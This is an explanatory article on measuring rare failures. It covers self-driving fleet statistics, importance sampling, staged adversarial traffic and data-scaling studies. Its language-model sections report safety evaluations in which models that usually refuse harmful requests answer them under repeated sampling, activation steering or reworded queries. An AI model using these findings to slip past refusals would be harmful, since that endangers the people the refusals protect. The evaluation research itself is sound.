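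For a very serious failure, the company may care most about whether it happens at all. If each exposure independently fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ exposures is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx 1-e^{-n\varepsilon}.$$

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a language model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The model produces one harmful answer a day on average. The chance of at least one is 63% on any given day and 95% over three days. People send language models billions of queries daily, and at one billion queries a day the same rate gives about 1,000 harmful answers.

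### Copies of one policy fail together

Human drivers differ from one another. If one in ten would react wrongly to a mattress, 100 encounters produce about ten wrong reactions, with a standard deviation of three. A fleet runs copies of a single policy. If that policy always takes its most probable action and the scenes are similar enough, every copy reacts the same way, so 100 encounters produce either no wrong reactions or 100. If there is a 10% chance that the policy reacts wrongly, the average is still ten, but the standard deviation is 30.

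Most of this luck evens out across thousands of unrelated hazards, but not when one cause puts many cars in the same situation at once. Suppose a power cut knocks out a city's traffic lights one evening while 5,000 of the fleet's cars are on the road. If one human driver in ten handles a junction with no working lights badly, 5,000 human drivers would make about 500 mistakes that evening, while the fleet may make none or 5,000.

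Test results need the same caution, because a second encounter with a mattress adds little information beyond the first. A standard correction from survey statistics estimates the equivalent number of independent encounters by dividing the total number, $n$, by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of encounters with each kind of hazard and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two encounters with the same kind. A test with 100 encounters for each of 100 kinds has 10,000 encounters, but if $\rho$ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 200 independent ones. If $\rho$ is 1, they are equivalent to 100, one for each kind.

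Sharing a policy also has an advantage, because one correction reaches every car, as in software recalls of self-driving fleets. Copies behave less alike when the policy samples its actions. For example, two copies of a language model can answer the same prompt differently, although both have the same probability of giving a harmful answer.

### What a clean test record proves

The simplest test is to run the system and count failures. If there are none in $n$ independent trials, the true failure rate $p$ could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

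$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After a million clean trips, the company can claim a failure rate of at most three in a million, which still allows three failures a week. To show with the same confidence that the fleet will average less than one failure a year, it would need about 156 million clean trips.

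The policy in the running example fails 370 times per million trips, so a test of just 10,000 trips has a 97.5% chance of containing at least one failure. Ordinary testing would therefore reveal before launch that something was wrong. It becomes difficult later, when the developers have fixed the common failures and want to show that the remaining failure rate is low enough.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Their benchmark was the 2013 American road-death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and they treated each mile as an independent trial. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this, the vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. At the benchmark rate, that distance would produce three deaths on average, in line with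 the rule of three.

Stronger claims need far more driving. To measure a rate to within 20%, testers must see $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ failures, which for deaths takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock give these distances for three kinds of outcome:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
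|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the shortest distance in the column for deaths and about 500 years to cover the longest. Demonstrating an improvement of 5% instead of 20% would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock consider these figures optimistic because they treat the human death rate as known and fixed, whereas the American rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. They concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone. At the time, Google's whole test fleet was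 55 cars, which had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously.

### Miles driven by late 2026

Fleets have since reached the smallest of the three figures for deaths. The mileage without a human driver listed by Waymo, the successor to Google's project, totals 271 million miles across five urban areas through June 2026. About 50 million of those miles came in the last three months of that period, according to an *Electrek* report quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the same pace in October. If that pace has held, the total passed 275 million in July and was around 350 million by the start of December.

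That doesn't mean Waymo has passed the 275-million-mile test, which requires a record without deaths. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes against an expected 58, a difference far too large to be chance if the benchmark is sound. But at the national rate, only about three deaths would be expected over 271 million miles, too few to detect a modest improvement.

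Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, while the benchmark rate of 1.09 covers every kind of American road and includes motorcycles. Waymo also changes its software, so older versions of the policy drove some of the 271 million miles.

At 200 million miles a year, Waymo would need more than 50 years to reach 11 billion miles. Larger improvements take far fewer miles to detect. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet with half the human death rate would need roughly 1.1 billion miles to show the difference, which Waymo would reach in about four more years. Waymo has already driven far enough to show a difference in ordinary crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million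 miles. A few million miles would have been enough to detect a difference of that size.

*Driving to safety* ignores everything known about a vehicle except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, argues that this is unrealistic because nobody would put a car on the road without many precautions and some confidence that those precautions work. Its author and colleagues therefore asked how much accident-free driving adds to the confidence developers already have.

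Suppose a car's death rate is either half the human rate or double it. Over 275 million miles, the good car would average 1.5 deaths and the bad one 6, so a record of no deaths is $e^{4.5}$, or 90, times as likely from the good car. After such a record, someone who began 50% confident that the car was good should be 99% confident. Someone who began at 1% should be just under 50%. The post similarly concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that final confidence depends heavily on initial confidence.

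### Importance sampling

Most test miles are uneventful and say little about rare failures. *Importance sampling* replaces them with tests in which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a test case $x$ in normal use, $q(x)$ its probability in the test, and $h(x)$ equal to 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. The failure rate in normal use is

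$$\sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x) \approx \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where the $k$ test cases $x_i$ come from $q$. A failure that the test made 1,000 times more common than it is in normal use counts for a thousandth as much.

Say the company simulates 1,000 trips and puts a mattress on the road in half of them, when the real frequency is one in a million. The policy fails in 50 of the 500 trips with a mattress. Each failure has a weight of one in a million divided by a half, or 0.000002, and the estimate is

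$$\frac{50 \times 0.000002}{1{,}000} = 10^{-7},$$

or one mattress failure per ten million trips. Its standard error is about 14%. To get 50 such failures from ordinary driving, the fleet would need around 500 million trips.

The test distribution $q$ must give some probability to every way of failing that can occur in use, since a failure with $q(x)=0$ never enters the sum. It must also not make any type of failure much too rare. If it does, most tests miss that failure and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional test catches it with an enormous weight and gives an estimate that is far too high. The best $q$ would draw only failures, in proportion to their probability in normal use, but constructing it would require already knowing where the system fails.

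The tester also has to know $p(x)$. The company in the example can put a mattress in a simulation, but it can't weight the result without knowing how often mattresses appear on real roads, and its recordings may not contain any.

### Staged traffic for testing cars

Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to driving in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They built a traffic simulator from recordings of ordinary driving, which supplies $p$, and trained the surrounding cars to test the autonomous one. Those cars behave normally nearly all the time, but at selected moments a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in.

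The dangerous moves have to be sparse. The weight of a whole test is a product of ratios, one for each decision by the surrounding traffic:

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \prod_{t}\frac{p(u_t\mid s_t)}{q(u_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $u_t$ is what the other cars do at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the traffic. If the test altered every decision, hundreds of ratios would multiply together and the weights would vary wildly. Where a car behaves normally the ratio is 1 or close to it, so only the few dangerous moments affect the product much.

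Ordinary reinforcement learning could not train these cars, because crashes were too rare to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the moments with no risk of a crash from the training data and joined up the rest, which they call dense learning. In a preliminary experiment, where the only aim was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, whereas a network trained on all the data made no progress. (Developers can also use such adversarial scenes to train the driving policy itself.)

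The basic test covered 400 metres of two-lane motorway. In normal simulated traffic, the autonomous car crashed about 1.6 times in ten million tests. Measuring that rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence, requires about 30 crashes, or 190 million tests. In the staged traffic, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often, and 91,000 tests were enough on average. That is about 2,100 times fewer tests, rather than 20,000 times fewer, because crashes with unequal weights each provide less information. For simulated trips of 25 kilometres, which are closer to a real commute, the reduction was about 940-fold.

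The team also tested a real car, a Lincoln running open-source driving software, on two test tracks with virtual traffic fed into its sensors. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and estimated that normal traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

In one way of training the surrounding cars, the network collected its own training data as it learned. It caused more and more crashes, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. A tester who judged the method by the number of crashes it found would have preferred this version despite its inaccurate estimate.

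The estimates are unbiased only in the sense that their average matches the crash rate in the traffic simulator. Feng and colleagues modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather or most other conditions. Mattresses never appear in the simulator, so a policy that drives into them would get the same score as one that brakes for them.

### Rare answers from language models

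A language model with a fixed prompt is an easier case, because the model computes the probability of any answer, so $p$ is known exactly. Angell and colleagues used these probabilities to measure how often models that normally refuse harmful requests answer them.

They began with brute force, giving five models 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, such as a request for help writing an email that tricks people out of their bank details. The queries contained no *jailbreak*, or wording designed to get past a model's refusal. Each model answered every query once in *greedy* mode, always choosing the most probable next token, and then 10,000 times with random sampling. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table shows the share of queries that got at least one harmful answer.

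| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A safety test with one answer per query would rate Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B about equally safe and would miss nearly all of the queries they can fail on. Stronger models may behave differently from these small ones, but the test would have the same blind spot for them.

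Errors by the judge could explain some of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of safe queries would be flagged at least once in 10,000 answers. But false alarms are probably not the main explanation. They accounted for at most 17.9% of queries for Olmo-3-7B, so most of Llama's 74.0% must be real unless the judge errs much more often on the other models' answers.

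Ten thousand answers per query is expensive. To use importance sampling instead, Angell and colleagues needed an unsafe model that resembled the safe one.

1. They collected the safe model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and took the difference between the two averages.

2. They added this difference, suitably scaled, to the activations while the model was writing, which made harmful answers more likely. This technique is called *activation steering*.

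3. To keep the weights from varying too much, they blended the steered model's probabilities with the original's and switched back to the original after a certain number of tokens. A search on a tenth of the queries chose the settings.

4. They sampled answers from the steered model, and multiplied each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one.

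With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers drawn by plain sampling have a 95% chance of containing no harmful one, and the rule of three would then only give an upper bound of 0.6%. The method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for two other faults, flattery of the user and hallucination, though with only 20 queries for each.

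The comparison with brute force left out queries for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful. It therefore provides little evidence of how accurate the method is for probabilities far below one in 10,000, where some of the reported estimates fall. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

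Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million. For a rewrite with much the same meaning, it was 28%. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from users who phrase the question differently.

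### Forecasting from a small test

A developer can test perhaps a thousand queries before release and then receive millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst of the later queries from the earlier ones. They start from the *elicitation probability* of a query, which is the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If the queries in use have elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the chance of at least one bad answer is

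$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which is the earlier formula without the assumption that every exposure is equally risky. Much of this risk often comes from a few queries with high $p_i$, and a small test probably contains none of them.

The forecast relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score,

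$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ falls roughly along a straight line once $\psi$ is high enough. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it until the share reaches one in $n$. The score at that point is the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries.

A straight line in these units means that $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or to two-thirds of its value. Two more tenfold increases in $n$ bring it to about 2.05, so a developer who had seen nothing above 1% would have reason to expect the worst query in 100,000 to have an elicitation probability of about 13%.

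Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72% were that close, but some misses were large enough to bring the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

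In most of these experiments, the behaviour was one exact sentence of instructions, because a model can compute the probability of a given sentence in a single pass. Real harmful answers can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, three out of four forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Sampling whole answers took a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues suggested reducing it with importance sampling, and Angell and colleagues have since provided a way to do that.

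They also made their own forecast, splitting the 7,725 rewritten queries at random into 30% for testing and 70% to stand for later use. They predicted the worst case in the second group well from the first. But a random split puts rewrites of the same question in both groups, so the later queries were less new than those the public would send a developer.

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and queries in use come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when they don't. They suggest that past usage or a small trial release can supply representative queries, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users find new uses as models improve. They checked forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. A forecast from a thousand queries to a billion covers a million-fold increase, and the ten highest scores from the test cannot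 show whether the line stays straight that far. If one query in ten million used a format that always defeated the model's refusals, a thousand test queries would almost certainly include none, and the ten highest scores would give no sign of the problem.

### Events outside the test distribution

Let $\alpha$ be the share of trips in use that involve something the test distribution cannot produce. The failure rate in use is then

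$$(1-\alpha)\,f_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,f_{\text{out}},$$

where $f_{\text{in}}$ is the failure rate on trips of the kind in the test and $f_{\text{out}}$ the rate on the others. More miles, staged traffic and straight-line forecasts all improve the estimate of $f_{\text{in}}$. Suppose the company has measured it, correctly, at one in ten million. If one trip in 10,000 falls outside the test and the policy fails on a tenth of those, the second term is one in 100,000. The true failure rate is then about 100 times the measured one, and at a million trips a week the fleet has ten failures a week instead of one every ten weeks.

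Test results contain no information about $\alpha$, so the company has to estimate it from the fleet's own logs. It can do this with the Good–Turing method, but only after the fleet has encountered some of the events in question.

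## Does collecting, mining or reweighting more demonstrations close the gap?

The company with 1,000,000 recorded trips can try to close the gap without changing its basic training method. It can record more trips, search a larger collection of driving data for unusual moments, or give more weight to the rare trips it already has. Several driving companies have measured how policies improve as training sets grow, but mostly with average scores, which rare events barely affect.

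### What more driving data has achieved

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues trained a small model at NVIDIA on datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, each twice the size of the last. The model took an image from one front camera and predicted the car's path over the next three seconds. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%.

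In open-loop evaluation, which compares predictions with a recording, the error at the end of the three seconds kept falling, but slowly. The last doubling took it from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. As a fraction of the error with 16 hours of data, the error after $x$ hours was close to

$$0.543 + 1.358\,x^{-0.396}.$$

At 8,192 hours the second term is about 0.04. If the curve is right, unlimited data of the same kind would improve this model by less than 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimated that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000 and 5% would take 273,000. These estimates may be optimistic, because a curve fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would reach an error that actually took 8,192. But part of the slowdown came from the size of the model, since a larger network reached the smaller one's best error with about 3,000 hours.

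Lane keeping gained the most from extra data. Lane changes improved more slowly, and turns improved steadily before starting to level off at the largest dataset size. With 8,192 hours, the error was 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.54 for lane changes and 1.73 for turns. In a separate test on 512 hours, two side cameras improved lane changes and turns by 4–5%, but the overall error barely reflected this because lane keeping was almost unchanged.

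Results were worse in closed-loop evaluation, where the policy's actions affect what it sees next. On two simulated highways with little traffic, the average distance before the car left the drivable area rose until the training set reached 256 hours, then stayed at around 1 km despite another 32-fold increase in data. Missing mass can't explain this plateau, because keeping to a lane is the most common behavior in the data. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to covariate shift. Differences between real and simulated images may also have contributed, although altering the training images to reduce those differences didn't remove the plateau.

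*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split with up to 4 million demonstrations, or about 30,000 hours. Open-loop error fell in proportion to $X^{-0.188}$, where $X$ is the number of demonstrations. In closed-loop simulation, scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising, while those for safety and comfort rose quickly at first and slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

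They then held the dataset at 2 million demonstrations and changed only the mixture. For one troublesome type of lane change, raising the number of examples from 4,972 to 21,836 cut the error by a third. The added examples were less than 1% of the dataset. If this type had followed the overall curve, the same improvement would have taken about eight times as much data of every kind. For a merge from a side road onto a highway, raising the number of examples from 643 to 2,569 cut the error by about a quarter.

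This is good evidence for collecting uncommon scenarios deliberately. However, the rarer of the two scenarios still made up one in 3,100 demonstrations, and Zheng and colleagues had hundreds more examples to add. They also measured the improvement only in open loop.

More ordinary data can also help with situations that were never recorded. Zheng and colleagues removed two of their 23 scenario types from training, including steering around an obstacle on a highway. With 50,000 demonstrations of the other types, the model did worse on the missing types than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the difference shrank, and the model did better on the highway obstacle than on the similar types. It had learned to drive fast and to steer around obstacles at low speed, and it could combine the two. Such a model may be able to handle a mattress on a motorway, but responding to a construction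 worker turning a stop sign around requires knowledge that combining learned skills doesn't provide.

### A more favourable result from Waymo

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, about 55 times NVIDIA's largest dataset. They increased model size and data together and found that closed-loop failures kept falling as computing power grew, following a power law plus a constant, as open-loop errors did.

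Several differences might explain why Waymo's closed-loop results improved when the others stalled. Its models received a map and the positions of road users instead of camera images, so their inputs in simulation were much like those in reality. At every step, the policy drew 128 possible paths and chose one near the middle of the group, with some preference for progress, which filters out stray plans. Baniodeh and colleagues stress that they changed only the scale, whereas many earlier comparisons between open-loop and closed-loop results involved models that differed in other ways too.

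Their definition of failure limits what the result shows about hazards. A 30-second scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled much further or less far than the human driver had, so hesitation counted the same as a crash.

Baniodeh and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn from the other road users in a recording. Ten miles of other people's driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrations by the test car's own driver. This could matter for rare events, because some members of the public tailgate, or skid and recover, which professional safety drivers rarely do. But the study measured only average loss, so it does not establish that training on the public's driving teaches a model to recover from a skid.

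Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, found that cloned policies improved little in simulation after about 20,000 scenes. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the expected positions of nearby vehicles from the policy's internal activations. With more data, policies became better at ignoring irrelevant vehicles, but before near-collisions they still registered the critical vehicle too late. When the researchers edited the activations to correct such a prediction, the plan decoded from the network often became safer. In those cases, the policy seems to have had a suitable manoeuvre available but not recognised the need for it in time.

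In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) argue that recorded actions alone give a large model too little to learn from. They also trained their model to predict future camera images, and the advantage from this grew as the dataset approached 70 million frames. This method extracts more from each recording, but the images come from the same recordings as the actions, so they add no hazards that weren't already recorded.

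### Searching for rare events

A fleet drives much more than anyone can label or train on, so developers *mine* its logs, searching automatically for the few moments worth keeping. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset of rare situations this way. Automatic filters kept 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles, or about 0.1%, and human reviewers accepted roughly 30% of that, leaving about 0.03% of the original driving.

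The filters combined hand-written rules with a language model that can interpret images. Waymo's software had already labelled the position and movement of road users, so a rule could detect an oncoming vehicle cutting across the car's path. The researchers sorted the results into 11 categories, including construction zones, cyclists and debris. For one category, they used Google's Gemini model to search for specific unusual objects.

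Mining makes large-scale recording practical. Suppose the company's cars monitor 10 million trips and save only the hazards. A perfect miner would save about 100,000 events and, if all 10,000 kinds are equally likely, would miss less than one kind on average. But if the miner can recognise only 80% of the kinds and the company trains only on what it saves, the other 2,000 never enter the training data, and the missing mass stays at or above 0.2% per trip however far the fleet drives. As when curators delete trips, the Good–Turing estimate would not reveal the loss.

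*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a more general miner to logs from the driving company Motional. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the difficulty of each 30-second clip from 1 to 10, using the front-camera video. Human experts then checked the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them. This figure doesn't measure how many difficult clips scored below 5. Checking a random sample of those lower-scoring clips would help, but if one in 100,000 contained a missed hazard, a review of 10,000 would have a 90% chance of finding none.

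Huang and colleagues also required that the unusual event change how the recorded car behaved, such as by making it brake or change lanes. This rule sensibly excludes a cow in a distant field, but it would also exclude a near miss the driver never noticed, which might be the most useful clip in the log.

Adding mined clips to training helped only slightly in the one direct measurement in WOD-E2E. Fine-tuning on the clips raised a Gemini-based model's score from 7.14 to 7.22, on a scale where raters give each possible path up to 10 points. The training set had only 2,037 clips of 20 seconds each, so a larger one might help more.

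### Giving rare recordings more weight

Reweighting changes how much each recording counts. The weighted loss is

$$L_w(\pi) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\left[-\log \pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right],$$

which is the ordinary behaviour-cloning loss when every $w_i$ is 1. To match a different mix of situations, developers set $w_i = d'(s_i)/d(s_i)$, where $d$ is how often the demonstrators met the situation and $d'$ is how often the developers want it to count. These are *importance weights*, the same correction that lets a tester estimate ordinary crash rates from staged traffic. If the fleet meets hazards five times as often as its demonstrators did, a weight of five on every hazard corrects for the difference, but only among hazards in the recordings.

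Grouping the recordings by kind of event shows why. If kind $k$ has $n_k$ recordings with an average loss of $\bar\ell_k$, then

$$L_w(\pi) = \frac1N\sum_k w_k\,n_k\,\bar\ell_k.$$

When $n_k$ is zero, the term is zero whatever the weight. $n_k$ is zero for about 3,680 of the company's 10,000 kinds of hazard.

When $n_k$ is one, the weight works but makes the policy depend heavily on one recording. A standard measure of the cost is the number of equally weighted recordings that would estimate the average loss as precisely,

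$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If the company gives its only mattress trip a weight of 100,000 and leaves the other 999,999 trips at 1, that trip makes up about 9% of the total weight, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ falls from a million to about 121. If the driver swerved because the next lane was empty, training pushes the policy strongly toward swerving, with no second example from which to learn to check the lane first.

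Weighting all hazards together reduces the effective sample size much less. With a weight of 99 on each of the roughly 10,000 trips with a hazard, those trips make up half the total weight, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is still about 39,600. This approach suits a policy that can learn one response, such as braking, from many kinds of obstacle. It also raises the share of rare events in each gradient, which should help with the signal-to-noise problem that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe.

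### Why weights can lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights may stop affecting predictions if training goes on long enough. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs with 17 weightings, ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the classifiers chose the more heavily weighted class more often. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear effect on how often they chose either class. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted classifiers agreed, compared with 78% of classifiers that differed only in their random starting point.

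A large network can fit every training example, as a lookup table can, so the examples need not compete and their relative weights stop mattering. Theorists had already proved that when a straight boundary can separate the data, gradient descent on a linear classifier ends up at the boundary farthest from the nearest examples of each class. That boundary depends on where those examples lie, not on their weights. Byrd and Lipton also saw the effect of weights fade in a language model they trained to detect paraphrases.

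L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals during training, each restored some of the effect of reweighting. Dropout, which switches off random units, did not. Byrd and Lipton found it unsatisfactory that the effect of an example's weight depends on the strength of an apparently unrelated setting.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later offered a theoretical explanation of why the effect of importance weights fades. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that theory also indicates weights can still affect performance on new data when training stops after a finite number of steps. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found a strong early effect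 that wore off.

How much this matters for behaviour cloning depends on how long the model is trained. Naumann and colleagues went through their largest dataset only twice, compared with 1,000 times in the cat-and-dog experiment. Drivers also do different things in similar situations, so a driving policy often can't fit all the recordings without memorising them. The danger is greater when developers fine-tune a large model for a long time on a few demonstrations, as they often do in robotics.

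### Training for the worst group or the worst losses

Instead of choosing weights in advance, a developer can train on whichever group the model currently handles worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise

$$\max_g \;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $n_g$ the number of examples in group $g$. In one of their datasets, photographs of waterbirds usually have water in the background and those of landbirds usually have land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a model can do well on average by looking at the background.

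With ordinary settings, the networks fitted nearly every training example, so the worst group's training loss was close to zero and the new objective had little to improve. The objective helped when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early or used a strong L2 penalty, either of which kept the networks from fitting nearly every example. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Task | Average loss, full training | Worst-group loss, full training | Average loss, early stopping | Worst-group loss, early stopping |
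|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

The improvement came with a drop of one to three percentage points in average accuracy compared with early stopping on the average loss. But that early stopping performed very badly on the rare group in the two image tasks, because a model that can't fit all the examples fails on the rare group first.

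The method needs to know which group each training example belongs to. The smallest group in these experiments had 56 examples, while more than half the hazards in the company's data have only one. If each kind of hazard is its own group, the maximum group loss may depend on one odd recording. Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding an allowance of $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant, because models tend to do worse on new data from small groups than on the training examples. The allowance grows as $n_g$ shrinks, but it can't be applied to a group with no examples, because that group has no loss.

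*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) needs no groups. At level $\alpha$ it is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of losses, which one can also write as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_c\left\{c + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max(\ell_i - c,\,0)\right\}.$$

At the minimum, $c$ is the threshold above which a loss counts among the worst. With $\alpha$ at 1%, the company would train on the 10,000 trips that its policy currently predicts worst, each with 100 times its usual weight. This is equivalent to training for the worst reweighting of the recorded trips in which no trip counts more than 100 times as much as before.

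A high loss means the policy gave the driver's action a low probability, whether or not there was any danger. If a good policy gives a driver's careless lane change a probability of 0.001, that recording has a loss of 6.9, and CVaR prioritises it. If a policy gives the correct reaction to a mattress a probability of 0.5, the loss on that recording is only 0.7. CVaR could therefore teach the policy to copy rare mistakes while neglecting a hazard that it handles correctly only half the time. Replacing the log loss with a measure of harm would avoid this, but the recordings don't include one. Sagawa and colleagues raise the related concern that preparing for too broad a set of possible distributions produces models that optimise for implausible ones.

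### Choosing data by predicted difficulty

In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022), Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues at Waymo used predictions of danger to choose training data for a new driving agent. They began with simulations in which earlier versions of Waymo's planning software had replayed recorded situations. They trained a *difficulty model* on these to predict, from the recording alone, whether such software would cause a collision or near miss. They then scored more than 5 million ten-second segments, from over 14,000 hours of driving, and used the scores to select the agent's training data.

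The table gives results from closed-loop simulation on 20,000 randomly chosen segments. A failure means colliding, leaving the road or leaving the planned route.

| Training data | Collisions | All failures |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1.46% | 3.33% |
| Random 10% | 1.50% | 3.28% |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15% | 5.91% |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23% | 3.10% |
| Hardest 1% | 1.39% | 3.66% |
| 10%, shifting gradually towards hard segments | 1.25% | 2.92% |

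The gradual shift, a form of *curriculum*, reduced collisions by about 15% compared with training on all the data. Training only on the hardest tenth made the agent worse on easy segments, which had become rare in its training data.

The study also tested choosing difficult segments more often, based on the agent's current losses. The agent then collided in 1.06% of test segments. When the researchers added importance weights to restore every segment's natural influence on the loss, collisions rose to 1.99%, worse than with random selection. The weights turned the objective back into an ordinary average and gave the easy segments, which the agent now saw only occasionally, large and erratic effects on training.

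Agents trained on the full dataset and on a random tenth of it performed equally well, but the other nine tenths may still have been useful. An event that occurs in one segment per million has only a 2% chance of appearing among 20,000 test segments, so the test could hardly detect any resulting loss in the agent's ability to handle such events. The agent also learned partly through an adversarial method rather than behaviour cloning alone, and Bronstein and colleagues did not test whether the gains carry over to other methods.

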